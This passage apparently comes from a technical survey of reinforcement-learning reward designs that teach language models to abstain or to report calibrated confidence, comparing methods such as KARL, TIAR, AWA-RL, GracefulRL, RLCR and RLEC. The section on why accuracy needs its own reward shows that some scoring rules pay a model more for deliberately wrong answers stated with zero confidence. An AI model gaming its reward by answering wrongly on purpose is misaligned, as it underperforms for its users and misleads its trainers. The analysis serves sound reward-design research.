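KARL beats the fixed reward in seven of the eight comparisons on the score that the ternary reward optimizes, so training with the fixed reward did not reach the highest achievable score. But KARL also makes more errors in all eight. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 4 points, the models trained with the fixed reward would win seven of the eight. KARL has no setting for a harsher penalty, and its effective penalty never exceeds 1 with mean-centred advantages.

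Gao and colleagues prefer a reliability score that weights errors more heavily the more a model answers. They report that KARL has the highest score on every dataset with both models, but on ARC-Challenge Qwen scores 91.1 with the fixed reward and 89.4 with KARL.

Most of the gain on NaturalQuestions seems to come from the two stages. When Gao and colleagues used the KARL reward alone from the start, Llama got 36.0 percent right and 14.0 percent wrong, close to the fixed reward's 34.9 and 11.5. This fits the calculation above, since the two rewards have almost the same effective penalty once most responses are abstentions. But on BioASQ, the KARL reward alone raised correct answers from 39.0 to 52.7 percent, so it helps on some questions outside the training set.

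As the switch moved from the start of training to the end, correct answers on NaturalQuestions rose from 36.0 to 50.6 percent and wrong ones from 14.0 to 31.4 percent. Switching halfway, the default, gave the best score under a penalty of 1. The share of first-stage questions with the binary reward had a less regular effect. Raising it from 50 to 75 percent should have encouraged answering, but abstention rose from 40.6 to 47.0 percent, so differences of a few points between these runs may be noise.

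### TIAR: credit added after normalization

In KARL, the credit for abstaining depends only on whether a group contains a correct answer. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the share of attempts that succeeded. If a group has c correct and w wrong answers, this share is q̂ = c/(c + w). With rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the average attempt earns 2q̂ − 1. *TIAR* sets the ideal reward for abstaining at the negative of this, 1 − 2q̂, which is +1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed.

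They derive the credit of 1 − 2q as the loss that abstaining avoids minus the gain it gives up. The fixed reward already responds to difficulty, although they argue that it treats all questions as equally difficult. Abstaining earns 0 and answering earns 2q − 1 on average, so abstaining earns 1 − 2q more than answering. Rewarding abstention with 1 − 2q doubles this difference but leaves the threshold at 0.5.

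Using the new reward in GRPO creates what Pan and colleagues call the coupling problem. All responses in a group share one mean and one standard deviation, so a higher reward for abstaining also changes the advantages of the answers. If a is the number of abstentions, the group's mean reward on a hard question rises by a(1 − 2q̂)/G, which leaves a correct answer's reward less far above the mean.

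In the earlier group of eight, with one correct answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers, q̂ is 1/6, so each abstention gets a reward of 2/3 instead of 0. The mean reward rises from −0.50 to −0.33 and the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.87. The correct answer's advantage drops from 2.12 to 1.54, although its own reward hasn't changed.

TIAR avoids this by standardizing the ordinary ternary rewards first and then adding 1 − 2q̂ to the advantage of each abstention. If every response in the group abstains, it adds nothing.

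| Response | Fixed ternary reward | 1 − 2q̂ in the reward | TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | 2.12 | 1.54 | 2.12 |
| Abstention (2) | 0.71 | 1.15 | 1.37 |
| Wrong (5) | −0.71 | −0.77 | −0.71 |

Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 656 questions from CRAG for 20 steps, with groups of eight. They tested it on AbstentionBench, a collection of datasets that mix answerable questions with ones that have no good answer, such as vague questions or questions that rest on a false premise. Abstention F1 combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Compared with the fixed reward, the coupled version lowered average accuracy from 67.07% to 66.31% and raised abstention F1 from 72.45 to 72.60. Accuracy fell on 16 datasets and rose on 6, while F1 rose on 13 and fell on 13.

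TIAR beat the fixed reward's F1 on 17 of 31 datasets. If each dataset were a coin flip, TIAR would win at least 17 of them 36 percent of the time. In the same comparison, accuracy averaged 72.6 percent with TIAR and 72.7 percent with the fixed reward. The paper gives two different averages for the same fixed-reward baseline, so only differences within one comparison are very informative. Pan and colleagues also claim the best F1 in five of six categories, but that count combines two models and includes ties. TIAR was best or tied in two categories with Llama and in three with Qwen3-8B.

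Each of these results comes from a single run, and the runs with a weaker adjustment suggest how much chance matters. On FreshQA, a set of questions about recent facts, accuracy was 54 percent with no adjustment, 37 percent at 0.3 times full strength, 56 percent at half strength and 55 percent at full strength. Pan and colleagues think that a small adjustment destabilizes training. An unlucky run would explain the 17-point drop equally well, and the drop is far larger than any gain they report for TIAR. So the coupling problem does follow from the arithmetic, but there is only weak evidence that fixing it improves a model.

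### When few responses answer

TIAR's estimate becomes crude when most responses abstain. At an answer rate of 0.1, 43 percent of groups of eight contain no answer and another 38 percent contain exactly one. With a single answer, q̂ is either 0 or 1. One wrong answer raises the advantage of each of the seven abstentions from 0.38 to 1.38. One correct answer lowers it from −0.38 to −1.38, whether that answer reflects knowledge or a lucky guess.

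These errors do average out. For any number of attempts, the expected value of q̂ is q, and the adjustment is linear in q̂. If each response begins with the decision to answer or abstain, the adjustment adds an expected push toward answering of

h × (2q − 1) × G × [(1 − h) − (1 − h)ᴳ].

The sign of TIAR's adjustment always agrees with a threshold of 0.5, but the adjustment shrinks faster than the ordinary GRPO push as answers become rare. At an answer rate of 0.01 in groups of eight, it adds less than 3 percent to that push, so TIAR does little for a model that has almost stopped answering.

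TIAR's extra push toward abstaining matters more on hard questions that the model still attempts. With a success rate of 0.1 and an answer rate of 0.9, the ordinary push toward abstaining averages 1.10 per group, and TIAR adds 0.58. A correct answer still gets its full advantage, but the model stops trying sooner, and its answers improve at a rate proportional to how often it tries. A high reward for abstaining on questions the model fails can therefore keep it from learning them, even with the coupling removed. KARL's second stage has the same drawback, which is one reason to put the stage that encourages answering first. Pan and colleagues don't report whether their models lost questions they could have learned.

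### AWA-RL: credit set before training

Measuring each question's success rate beforehand avoids the noise of estimating it from a single group. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, do this for search agents, which are models that look things up in several steps before answering. Their method, AWA-RL, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a variable reward for abstaining. With these values, the abstention reward equals the confidence threshold t*.

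Before the run, the trainer measures how often a model trained without abstention answers each question correctly. This pass rate p, raised to at least 0.05, gives a base reward for abstaining of

1 − pᵞ,

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question with the minimum pass rate, 0.13 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.9. If the success rate stays where it was measured, answering pays above 0.5 for γ = 1 and above about 0.25 for γ = 0.2.

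The pass rate can go out of date as the model trains. With γ = 1, abstaining on a question with a pass rate of 0.1 earns 0.9. If training raises the model's success rate to 0.6, abstaining still earns more on average than answering, so the reward discourages an answer the model has since learned. With γ = 0.2, abstaining on that question earns only 0.37, so answering can become the better choice as the model improves.

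AWA-RL also compares the batch's abstention rate with a rate predicted from the pass rates, the average of 1 − pᵞ. On every question, the reward for abstaining falls toward −1 if the model abstains more than predicted and rises toward 1 if it abstains less. For example, if the predicted rate is 30 percent and the base reward on a question is 0.37, abstaining on that question earns less than a wrong answer once the model abstains on more than 49 percent of the batch. At 80 percent, abstaining earns −0.61.

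This correction directly targets the general tendency to abstain, which causes collapse. It works despite the division by the standard deviation because it changes the order of the rewards. However, it can reinforce wrong answers while it is active. It also can't help a model that abstains on everything, since all rewards in a group are then equal.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 questions and averaged the results over three benchmarks that require combining several facts. In these runs, the model had already learned to search from a stronger model's examples.

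| Abstention reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 19.3% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 21.0% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

With γ = 0.2, AWA-RL makes about as many errors as training with a fixed abstention reward of 0.2, and its accuracy is four points higher. The advantage is smaller at higher abstention rates. Zhang and colleagues combine accuracy and precision (the share of given answers that are correct) into one score, which rises from 0.556 without an abstention reward to 0.585 with γ = 0.2.

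The difference was much larger without the initial examples. A fixed reward of 0.05 led to 99.9 percent abstentions, although answering should earn more on average at any success rate above 0.05. AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 got 45.9 percent right and abstained on 24.6 percent. Dividing by the standard deviation could explain the collapse, because in groups without a correct answer it makes a gap of 0.05 between abstaining and failing count as much as a gap of 1. A very low initial success rate could also explain it. In either case, the batch correction probably did more to prevent collapse than the pass rates, whose effect on the size of the reward mostly cancels when answers are rare, but the main results don't test the two parts separately.

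### Generous, then cut

A schedule needs only the average success rate, not an estimate for each question. Bottman and Oblomkov propose a two-step rule they call "generous, then cut". As before, b is the guaranteed reward, r is the reward for an accepted attempt, and p is the success rate of attempts.

1. Train with a payment for successful attempts high enough that pr/b is above 1, so that attempting pays on average and the success rate rises.
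2. Once the current success rate would keep pr/b above 1 under the intended payments, switch to them.

Their main evidence is the earlier comparison on the harder Datalog problems, whose proofs are three levels deep. At the intended rewards, pr/b was 0.92 for the original model. Runs that used these rewards from the start fell to attempting 4 to 15 percent of the problems before partly recovering, while the three runs that first trained on verified answers alone kept attempting at least 67 percent. Another model, switched to the intended rewards slightly early, when pr/b was 0.93, was still attempting 83 percent at the end, so the second step may be stricter than necessary.

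Applying this to abstention is an inference, because honesty and dishonesty swap places between the two tasks.

| | Datalog problems | Questions with abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed payment | Claiming that the conclusion follows, a bluff when it doesn't | "I don't know", the honest choice when unsure |
| Payment only if the checker accepts | Listing everything that does follow, the honest choice | An answer, which may be made up |
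| Collapse | The model bluffs | The model abstains |
| Generous phase | Higher pay for verified lists | Lower penalty λ |
| Cut | Lower pay for verified lists | Higher penalty λ |

The incentives match because r/b corresponds to (1 + λ)/λ. For abstention, the rule would start the penalty below the break-even value q/(1 − q) and raise it to the target once the current break-even value exceeds that target.

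Two differences could prevent the transfer. First, half of the Datalog problems have conclusions that do follow, so the model keeps using the claim with the guaranteed reward where it is true. An ordinary question set has nothing comparable to keep the model saying "I don't know". Second, a first phase that rewards only verified answers corresponds to the binary reward, and in the KARL experiments such a phase removed abstention so completely that the second stage couldn't bring it back. A small positive penalty, or some unanswerable questions, might prevent that loss.

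The success rate may also never rise far enough for the rule to allow a larger penalty. Training with the binary reward brought Llama to 56.3 percent on NaturalQuestions. The break-even penalty at that rate is 1.29, so the rule would allow a penalty of 1 but not 4.

Too generous a reward for the riskier verdict caused a different problem when Bottman and Oblomkov asked two models to judge computer programs. The verdict "correct" earned a guaranteed reward, while "buggy" earned one only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. When pr/b was 3, one model called only 45 percent of the correct programs correct, and the other 52 percent. The equivalent problem for abstention would be a model that answers questions when it should abstain, which is tolerable only if the second phase can undo it.

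### Credit that follows the success rate

A trainer can also adjust the abstention reward continuously instead of switching once. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) test this in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* as a baseline for their own method. Their term "fallback" covers abstentions and other harmless actions. A success earns 1, an error earns 0 and a fallback earns c, so c is again the threshold t*.

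Their maze experiment shows the difficulty of using a fixed c. A network with 4 million parameters can try to reach a goal or walk to a safe square that is easy to reach. Its initial success rate was about 0.2. With RLOO advantages and c = 0.1, it stopped using the safe square. With c = 0.2, it kept some successes but soon stopped improving. At every tested value of 0.3 or higher, it went only to the safe square. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, so this is another collapse that happened without that step.

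The baseline sets c to α times the running success rate, with α at most 1. That rate counts every response, so it estimates hq, not q. As the model abstains more, the reward for abstaining falls, but this only protects against collapse into abstaining. The success rate over all responses can't exceed the rate the model would achieve by answering everything, so answering everything always earns at least as much as abstaining on everything. The reward can still favor abstaining on individual hard questions, but overall the model is likely to drift toward answering.

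This happened when Arora and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics with five levels of caution, stated in the prompt and matched by values of α from 0 to 0.8. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's fallback rate fell below 0.5 percent around step 260 and stayed there. The 4-billion-parameter model first fell back on about 30 percent of its attempts and would have looked like a success if training had stopped at step 800, but it lost the behavior around step 850 and ended with an error rate of about 57 percent.

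### Replacing the average reward

Arora and colleagues' own method, GracefulRL, changes what the training maximizes. For each question, the objective is

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error).

The logarithm of the success probability falls without limit as that probability approaches 0, so never succeeding is the worst possible outcome. With answer rate h and success rate q, the two probabilities are hq and 1 − h(1 − q). For a fixed q between 0 and 1, the best answer rate is 1 if q is at least c, and (1 − c)/(1 − q) otherwise. The threshold is the same as under Chow's rule, but below it the answer rate declines gradually instead of dropping to 0. With c = 0.8, which corresponds to a penalty of 4, a model with a success rate of 0.5 should still answer 40 percent of the time. It makes more errors than it would under Chow's rule, but it keeps producing the answers that would reveal an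 improvement.

To estimate this from a group, the trainer divides a credit of 1 − c among the successes and a credit of c among all responses that aren't errors, then subtracts the group's mean. For example, the advantages in a group of eight with one answer and seven abstentions, at c = 0.8, follow from this formula without the small smoothing constant that Arora and colleagues add.

| | Fixed reward, mean-centred | GracefulRL |
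|---|---|---|
| The one answer is correct | +0.175 | +0.175 |
| The one answer is wrong | −0.70 | −0.10 |
| Answering gains if q exceeds | 0.80 | 0.36 |

When answers are rare, GracefulRL divides the penalty by G − 1, which explains how it can escape near-total abstention and why it needs large groups. Arora and colleagues prove that the exact gradient doesn't vanish as the fallback rate approaches 1, but the proof doesn't cover updates estimated from samples. A group without a success gives no credit for success, so the average update still shrinks as the answer rate falls. In the maze, with c = 0.8, runs with 16 and 32 attempts per update collapsed, while runs with 64 kept some successes.

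The mathematics runs used 32 responses per question. On recent problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 4-billion-parameter model answered wrongly on 79.1 percent of attempts in its least cautious setting and 8.9 percent in its most cautious one (c = 0.8), while the share of correct answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. If the model answered everything in the least cautious setting, then in the most cautious one it got about 18 percent right and abstained on about 73 percent. That would make it right on two thirds of the problems it answered, which is below the 80 percent threshold, as one would expect from an objective that keeps some risky answers.

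With c = 0.4, the smaller model ended up abstaining on every training problem under RLOO, while under GracefulRL it succeeded 21 percent of the time and abstained 58 percent of the time. In Minesweeper, where falling back means avoiding mines without finishing the board, RLOO also collapsed. With GracefulRL and c = 0.5, the model solved 77.4 percent of the boards and hit a mine on 6.0 percent, compared with 67.4 and 17.0 percent when it was trained without credit for falling back. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely led the model to positions from which it could still win.

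### What small groups do to each estimate

KARL depends most on the group size. A single correct answer in a group of eight changes how KARL labels a question, and a correct answer is less likely when the model abstains more often. If the success rate of its answers is 0.3, KARL wrongly labels the question unknown in 6 percent of groups when the model always answers, 27 percent when it answers half the time and 78 percent when it answers a tenth of the time. The meaning of the label also depends on the group size, because the threshold for answering when abstentions are rare is about 0.32 in groups of four, 0.20 in groups of eight and 0.13 in groups of sixteen.

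| Method | What it has to estimate | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| KARL | Whether the model can solve the question, from one group | Small groups and frequent abstention make solvable questions look unknown |
| TIAR | Success rate on the question, from the answers in one group | Often 0 or 1, and missing if nothing answers; errors average out |
| AWA-RL | Success rate on each question before training, and the batch's abstention rate | Little dependence on G, but the success rates go out of date |
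| Generous, then cut | Average success rate of attempts | Little dependence on G, but too few answers remain if the model nearly stops attempting |
| Running success rate | Average success rate over all responses | Little dependence on G, but abstentions count as failures |
| GracefulRL | Shares of successes and non-errors in one group | Groups without a success only discourage errors |

A success rate averaged over a batch is much more precise than one estimated from a single group. With 64 questions and eight answers each, the standard error of a 50 percent success rate is about 2 percentage points, if the answers are independent. But the model can't learn from a batch average which questions to skip. A trainer could get a better estimate for each question without larger groups by combining that question's results from several passes through the data, with more weight on recent ones. That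 wouldn't have been possible in the KARL runs, which used each question once, and TIAR's 20 steps covered its 656 questions only about twice.

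## Can the model report its confidence and leave abstention to deployment?

The methods in the previous section all reward abstention during training. Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and gives a probability that its answer is right. In deployment, a program withholds any answer whose stated probability is below the threshold t*. With a penalty of 4, for example, users see only answers with a stated probability of at least 0.8.

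A model that never abstains in training can't collapse into abstaining on everything, and each of its responses provides evidence about what it knows. A developer can also adjust the penalty later by changing one number in the program, without retraining. But all of this depends on the model stating accurate probabilities.

### Scoring a stated probability

Let s be the stated confidence, and let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is

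1 − (Y − s)².

If the answer is correct with probability q, the average score is

1 − q(1 − q) − (s − q)².

Only the last term depends on s, and it is zero when s equals q, so the model earns the highest average reward by stating its true success rate. If that rate is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, stating 0.5 earns 0.75 and stating 1 earns 0.70.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every q, stating q earns more on average than stating anything else. Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test, such as 1 − |Y − s|. Its average is qs + (1 − q)(1 − s), a straight line in s, so a model with a success rate of 0.7 would earn most by claiming to be certain.

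Under the Brier score, the average gain from raising s slightly is proportional to 2(q − s), without the factor h(1 − h) that makes learning fade when a model rarely answers. Che and colleagues compared the two approaches in the simulation where the ternary reward left the model answering nothing under greedy decoding. With weak, medium and strong signals of each question's difficulty, the confidence-reporting rule answered 3.4, 24.6 and 44.2 percent of the questions, compared with 3.5, 25.9 and 46.9 percent for the best possible policy.

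The score has to differ between low confidences, such as 0.2 and 0.6, even if the program will withhold both answers. When Che and colleagues gave every stated confidence below a threshold of 0.75 the same score, the learned confidence fell only to 0.7499 and stayed there. With a stronger pull toward the starting point, it settled above the threshold, so the program would have shown answers it should have withheld.

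A related problem can arise if the model writes its confidence as text. The model learns only from the numbers it samples, so a model that always wrote "0 percent" would rarely get a chance to correct itself. Che and colleagues consider this harmless in practice because language models usually start out overconfident.

### Why accuracy needs its own reward

A model rewarded only by the Brier score can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose than by trying. A model that states its true success rate q earns 1 − q + q² on average, which is lowest at q = 0.5. For example, a model with a 25 percent chance of solving a problem earns 0.81 on average if it tries and reports 25 percent, but 1 if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0 percent.

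Che and colleagues therefore add a reward of α for a correct answer. The expected total for an accurately reported success rate becomes 1 + (α − 1)q + q²:

| Success rate | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

With α = 0, raising the success rate lowers the expected reward until the rate passes one half. With α = 1, a higher success rate always earns more, but the gain is tiny when the rate is near zero. For a given stated confidence s, a correct answer earns α − 1 + 2s more than a wrong one. If α is 1 and the model has learned to state 0 percent confidence on a hard question, correct and wrong answers earn the same, so the reward gives no incentive to improve. With any α above 1, a correct answer earns more even at 0 percent confidence.

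*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses α = 1 in its method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). It proves that a model earns the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's true probability of being right. This is consistent with the stricter condition of Che and colleagues, which concerns whether gradual training can reach that response. In practice, α = 1 may be enough for a model that starts out overconfident and often right.

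Damani and colleagues show that adding the logarithmic score to a correctness reward can favor wrong answers, because the score, though strictly proper, has no lower bound. It gives log s for a correct answer and log(1 − s) for a wrong one, where s is the stated confidence. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a model that has a 60 percent chance of being correct and says so earns 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. Raising the correctness reward narrows the range of success rates where trying to answer correctly scores worse than being deliberately wrong, but no finite reward eliminates it.

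### Che and colleagues' training runs

Che and colleagues tested the combined reward with α = 2 on the mixture of hard and easy trivia questions that had made their models stop answering. This time the model had to answer every question.

A linear probe, a simple formula with trainable weights, calculated the model's confidence from its internal activations after the model had read the question. The model did not write its confidence down. The table shows the results after 8,000 steps with a threshold of 0.818. Coverage is measured on the easy questions, nearly all of which the model should answer. The last column is the average of (Y − s)², so lower is better.

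| Model | Coverage before | Coverage after | Accuracy after | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, three seeds | 0.47 | 0.78 to 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one seed | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

The smaller model's accuracy started at 0.43 and its squared error at 0.27. A shorter run with a different optimizer raised its coverage only to about 0.60 and left the squared error nearly unchanged.

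The runs show that requiring the models to answer prevented the collapse on this mixture, and that the models kept improving. The runs are weaker evidence that the probe can tell which answers are wrong. A probe that always reported the model's average accuracy as its confidence would have a squared error of 0.69 × 0.31, or 0.21, for the smaller model and 0.06 for the larger one. If accuracy and squared error cover the same questions, the measured errors are about the same. The lower error after training could therefore come mostly from better answers. High coverage of easy questions also doesn't show how many wrong answers to hard questions the program would let through.

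Che and colleagues think that the probe limited the results more than the reward did. The 7B model's probe fitted its calibration data nine times better than the 1.5B model's, yet at first it withheld more than half of the easy answers. It ranked questions better, but its probabilities near the threshold were still too low.

### Confidence in the model's own words

RLCR trains a model to reason, answer, analyze its own uncertainty, and then state its confidence as a number. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, using a modified version of GRPO, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

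In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Ranking is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than chance. The last two columns are averages over six datasets that the model did not train on.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
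|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the binary reward was right 63 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, as one would expect if it reported near-certainty every time. RLCR almost eliminated this error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. But its ranking score of 0.69 means many wrong answers still received higher confidence than correct ones, so a confidence threshold would withhold some correct answers and let some wrong ones through.

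The separate classifier came close to RLCR. It is a second model that learns to predict whether the first model's answers are right, so it requires running two large models. Che and colleagues note that any method of this kind also avoids the collapse.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, presented at ICLR 2026, adds a threshold chosen by the user. The model gives its probability of being correct and abstains if this is below the threshold. It can also flag individual claims in a longer response. After a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics, rejecting uncertain responses raised the logarithm of its ratio of correct to wrong answers by 0.806 on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. These gains measure how well the models filter their answers, so the larger gain doesn't mean that the small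 model solved more problems. The paper also reports that the skill carried over to factual questions.

### When the division distorts confidence

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can encourage overconfidence even when the scoring rule is strictly proper. The effect is easiest to see in forecasting, where all the responses in a group predict the same event and the checker scores them against the same outcome.

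Suppose an event has probability q and the responses state probabilities close to an average of s. One response states a probability slightly above the average, by an amount d. Under the Brier score, its mean-centred advantage is approximately

- +2(1 − s)d if the event happens
- −2sd if it doesn't

The average is 2(q − s)d, so training raises the stated probability only while it is below q. But the standard deviation of the scores contains the same factor, 2(1− s) or 2s, which therefore cancels. If D is the standard deviation of the stated probabilities, the standardized advantage is +d/D if the event happens and −d/D if it doesn't. Its average is

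(2q − 1) × d/D.

This is positive whenever q is above one half, however high the stated probability already is, so training pushes a 70 percent forecast toward 100 percent, as the improper score 1 − |Y − s| would. The penalty for a wrong answer disappears in the same way from groups with only two reward levels.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive a general version for events with any number of outcomes. In large groups, the update aims at a probability for outcome k proportional to

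qₖ/(σₖ + ε),

where qₖ is the outcome's true probability, σₖ is the standard deviation of the scores when that outcome occurs, and ε is the small constant in the denominator. The target is correct only if σₖ is the same for every outcome. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. Ye and colleagues credit the result on overconfidence in yes-or-no forecasts to Bereket and Leskovec (2025).

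Ye and colleagues tested this on GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, so the evidence here isn't limited to small models. The model searched a news archive and gave probabilities for the outcomes of events from Polymarket, a prediction market. They trained the model with each of two scores, both with and without the division, using groups of 16. The table gives results on 230 later events. The Brier error sums the squared errors over all outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

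| Score used in training | Divided by standard deviation | Brier error (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | −2.01 |
| Brier | no | 0.673 | −1.52 |
| Logarithmic | yes | 0.779 | −2.13 |
| Logarithmic | no | 0.687 | −1.54 |

The untrained model had a Brier error of 0.731 on this benchmark, so training with the division seems to have made its forecasts worse. In the first run, 121 of the 3,188 forecasts were unusable and got the worst possible score, which explains part of the gap. But the two runs with the logarithmic score had similar numbers of unusable forecasts, and their gap was just as large. The division also significantly worsened both scores when Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both runs.

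It had no significant effect on how often the outcome given the highest probability occurred (p = 0.10 and 0.11). Most of the damage came from overconfidence, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could have missed it.

Che and colleagues estimate that dividing by the group's standard deviation distorts reported confidence by an amount that shrinks like 1/G, where G is the group size. Their estimate applies to ordinary questions, where each response gives its own answer and some are right while others are wrong. In a large group, the standard deviation is nearly the same each time the question is sampled, and dividing by a fixed number doesn't change which confidence earns the most reward. In forecasting, the standard deviation depends on how the event turned out, so the distortion remains however large the group is.

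The forecasting problem can also occur on ordinary questions when groups are small. If the model has a success rate of 0.9, all the answers are correct in 43 percent of groups of eight, but in only 0.1 percent of groups of 64. In an all-correct group, the responses differ only in their stated confidence, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns tiny differences into full-sized advantages for the most confident ones. Che and colleagues recommend dropping the division for confidence reports as well, which removes the distortion in both cases.

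### Stating the target in the prompt

A single model can also work with several confidence thresholds without reporting a probability. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* introduces RLEC, in which the prompt includes a confidence target t and the model itself decides whether to answer. The penalty for a wrong answer depends on the target, so a target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9.

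An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, used the same rewards with GRPO, but its models made about the same number of errors at every target. The RLEC researchers found that most groups had only one or two distinct reward values, so the penalty, and therefore the target, had little effect on the standardized advantages.

RLEC uses mean-centred advantages instead. High targets then produce very large penalties that can dominate training, so RLEC multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, which leaves the threshold at t. The exponent b rises from 0 to 1 during training. At a target of 0.9, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −9 at the start, but 0.1 and −0.9 at the end. The larger early rewards help the model learn to respond to the target, and the smaller later ones make training more stable.

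RLEC still trains abstention as an action, so it could collapse in principle. The mixture of targets may prevent this. A tenth of the training prompts have a target of 0, and the rest have targets spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. Averaged over these targets, answering every prompt earns more than always abstaining if the success rate is above about 0.58 at the start of training and 0.41 at the end. These thresholds follow from the rewards, but the researchers did not test whether the mixture prevents collapse.

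Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with RLEC on mathematics and HotpotQA questions and tested on eight benchmarks. As the target accuracy rose from 10 to 90 percent, abstention rose from about 19 to 49 percent and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68 to 81 percent, nine points short of the highest target. RLEC's calibration was comparable to RLCR's at this size. With a 30-billion-parameter model, RLEC was overconfident less often than RLCR.

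### Commitment and forced guesses

A model's stated confidence may reflect how firmly it has committed to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. Che and colleagues, who cite this finding from Kumaran and colleagues (2026), acknowledge that their own runs used a probe and so don't test confidence stated in words. Damani and colleagues saw a similar problem when they measured confidence by the probability of the answer's tokens. The model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning, before it wrote the answer out, so the probability was too high and the calibration error was 0.36.

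Training on actual outcomes should reduce this problem, and RLCR's results on HotpotQA suggest that it does, but RLCR's calibration error on unfamiliar datasets was still 0.21. Errors of that size matter when the penalty is harsh. With a penalty of λ = 4 for wrong answers, a model that reports 80 percent confidence but is right only 60 percent of the time loses an average of one point per answer. Che and colleagues show that inaccurate confidence lowers the average score per question by at most 1 + λ times the average confidence error, so an average error of 0.1 could lower it by up to half a point at that penalty. A developer could reduce the error by recalibrating the probabilities on questions similar to those users will ask.

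Grading errors can also distort the model's reported confidence. If a language model grades the answers and sometimes accepts vague or hedged text as correct, the model being trained learns to predict the grader's approval rate, which will be higher than its true success rate. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can check.

The other main objection is that the model has to produce an answer even when it has no good basis for one. The reward for correctness encourages the best available guess on every question, so training doesn't teach the model to say "I don't know". Anyone who runs the model without the program that withholds answers will see those guesses, perhaps with a low probability attached. The approach also works poorly for questions that lack essential information, where a useful response would explain what is missing.

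Developers can instead tell the model to apply the threshold itself. In one experiment, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instructed models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and give it only if the rating was above a stated threshold. This doesn't need a separate program, but the model has to follow the instruction as well as judge its confidence correctly.
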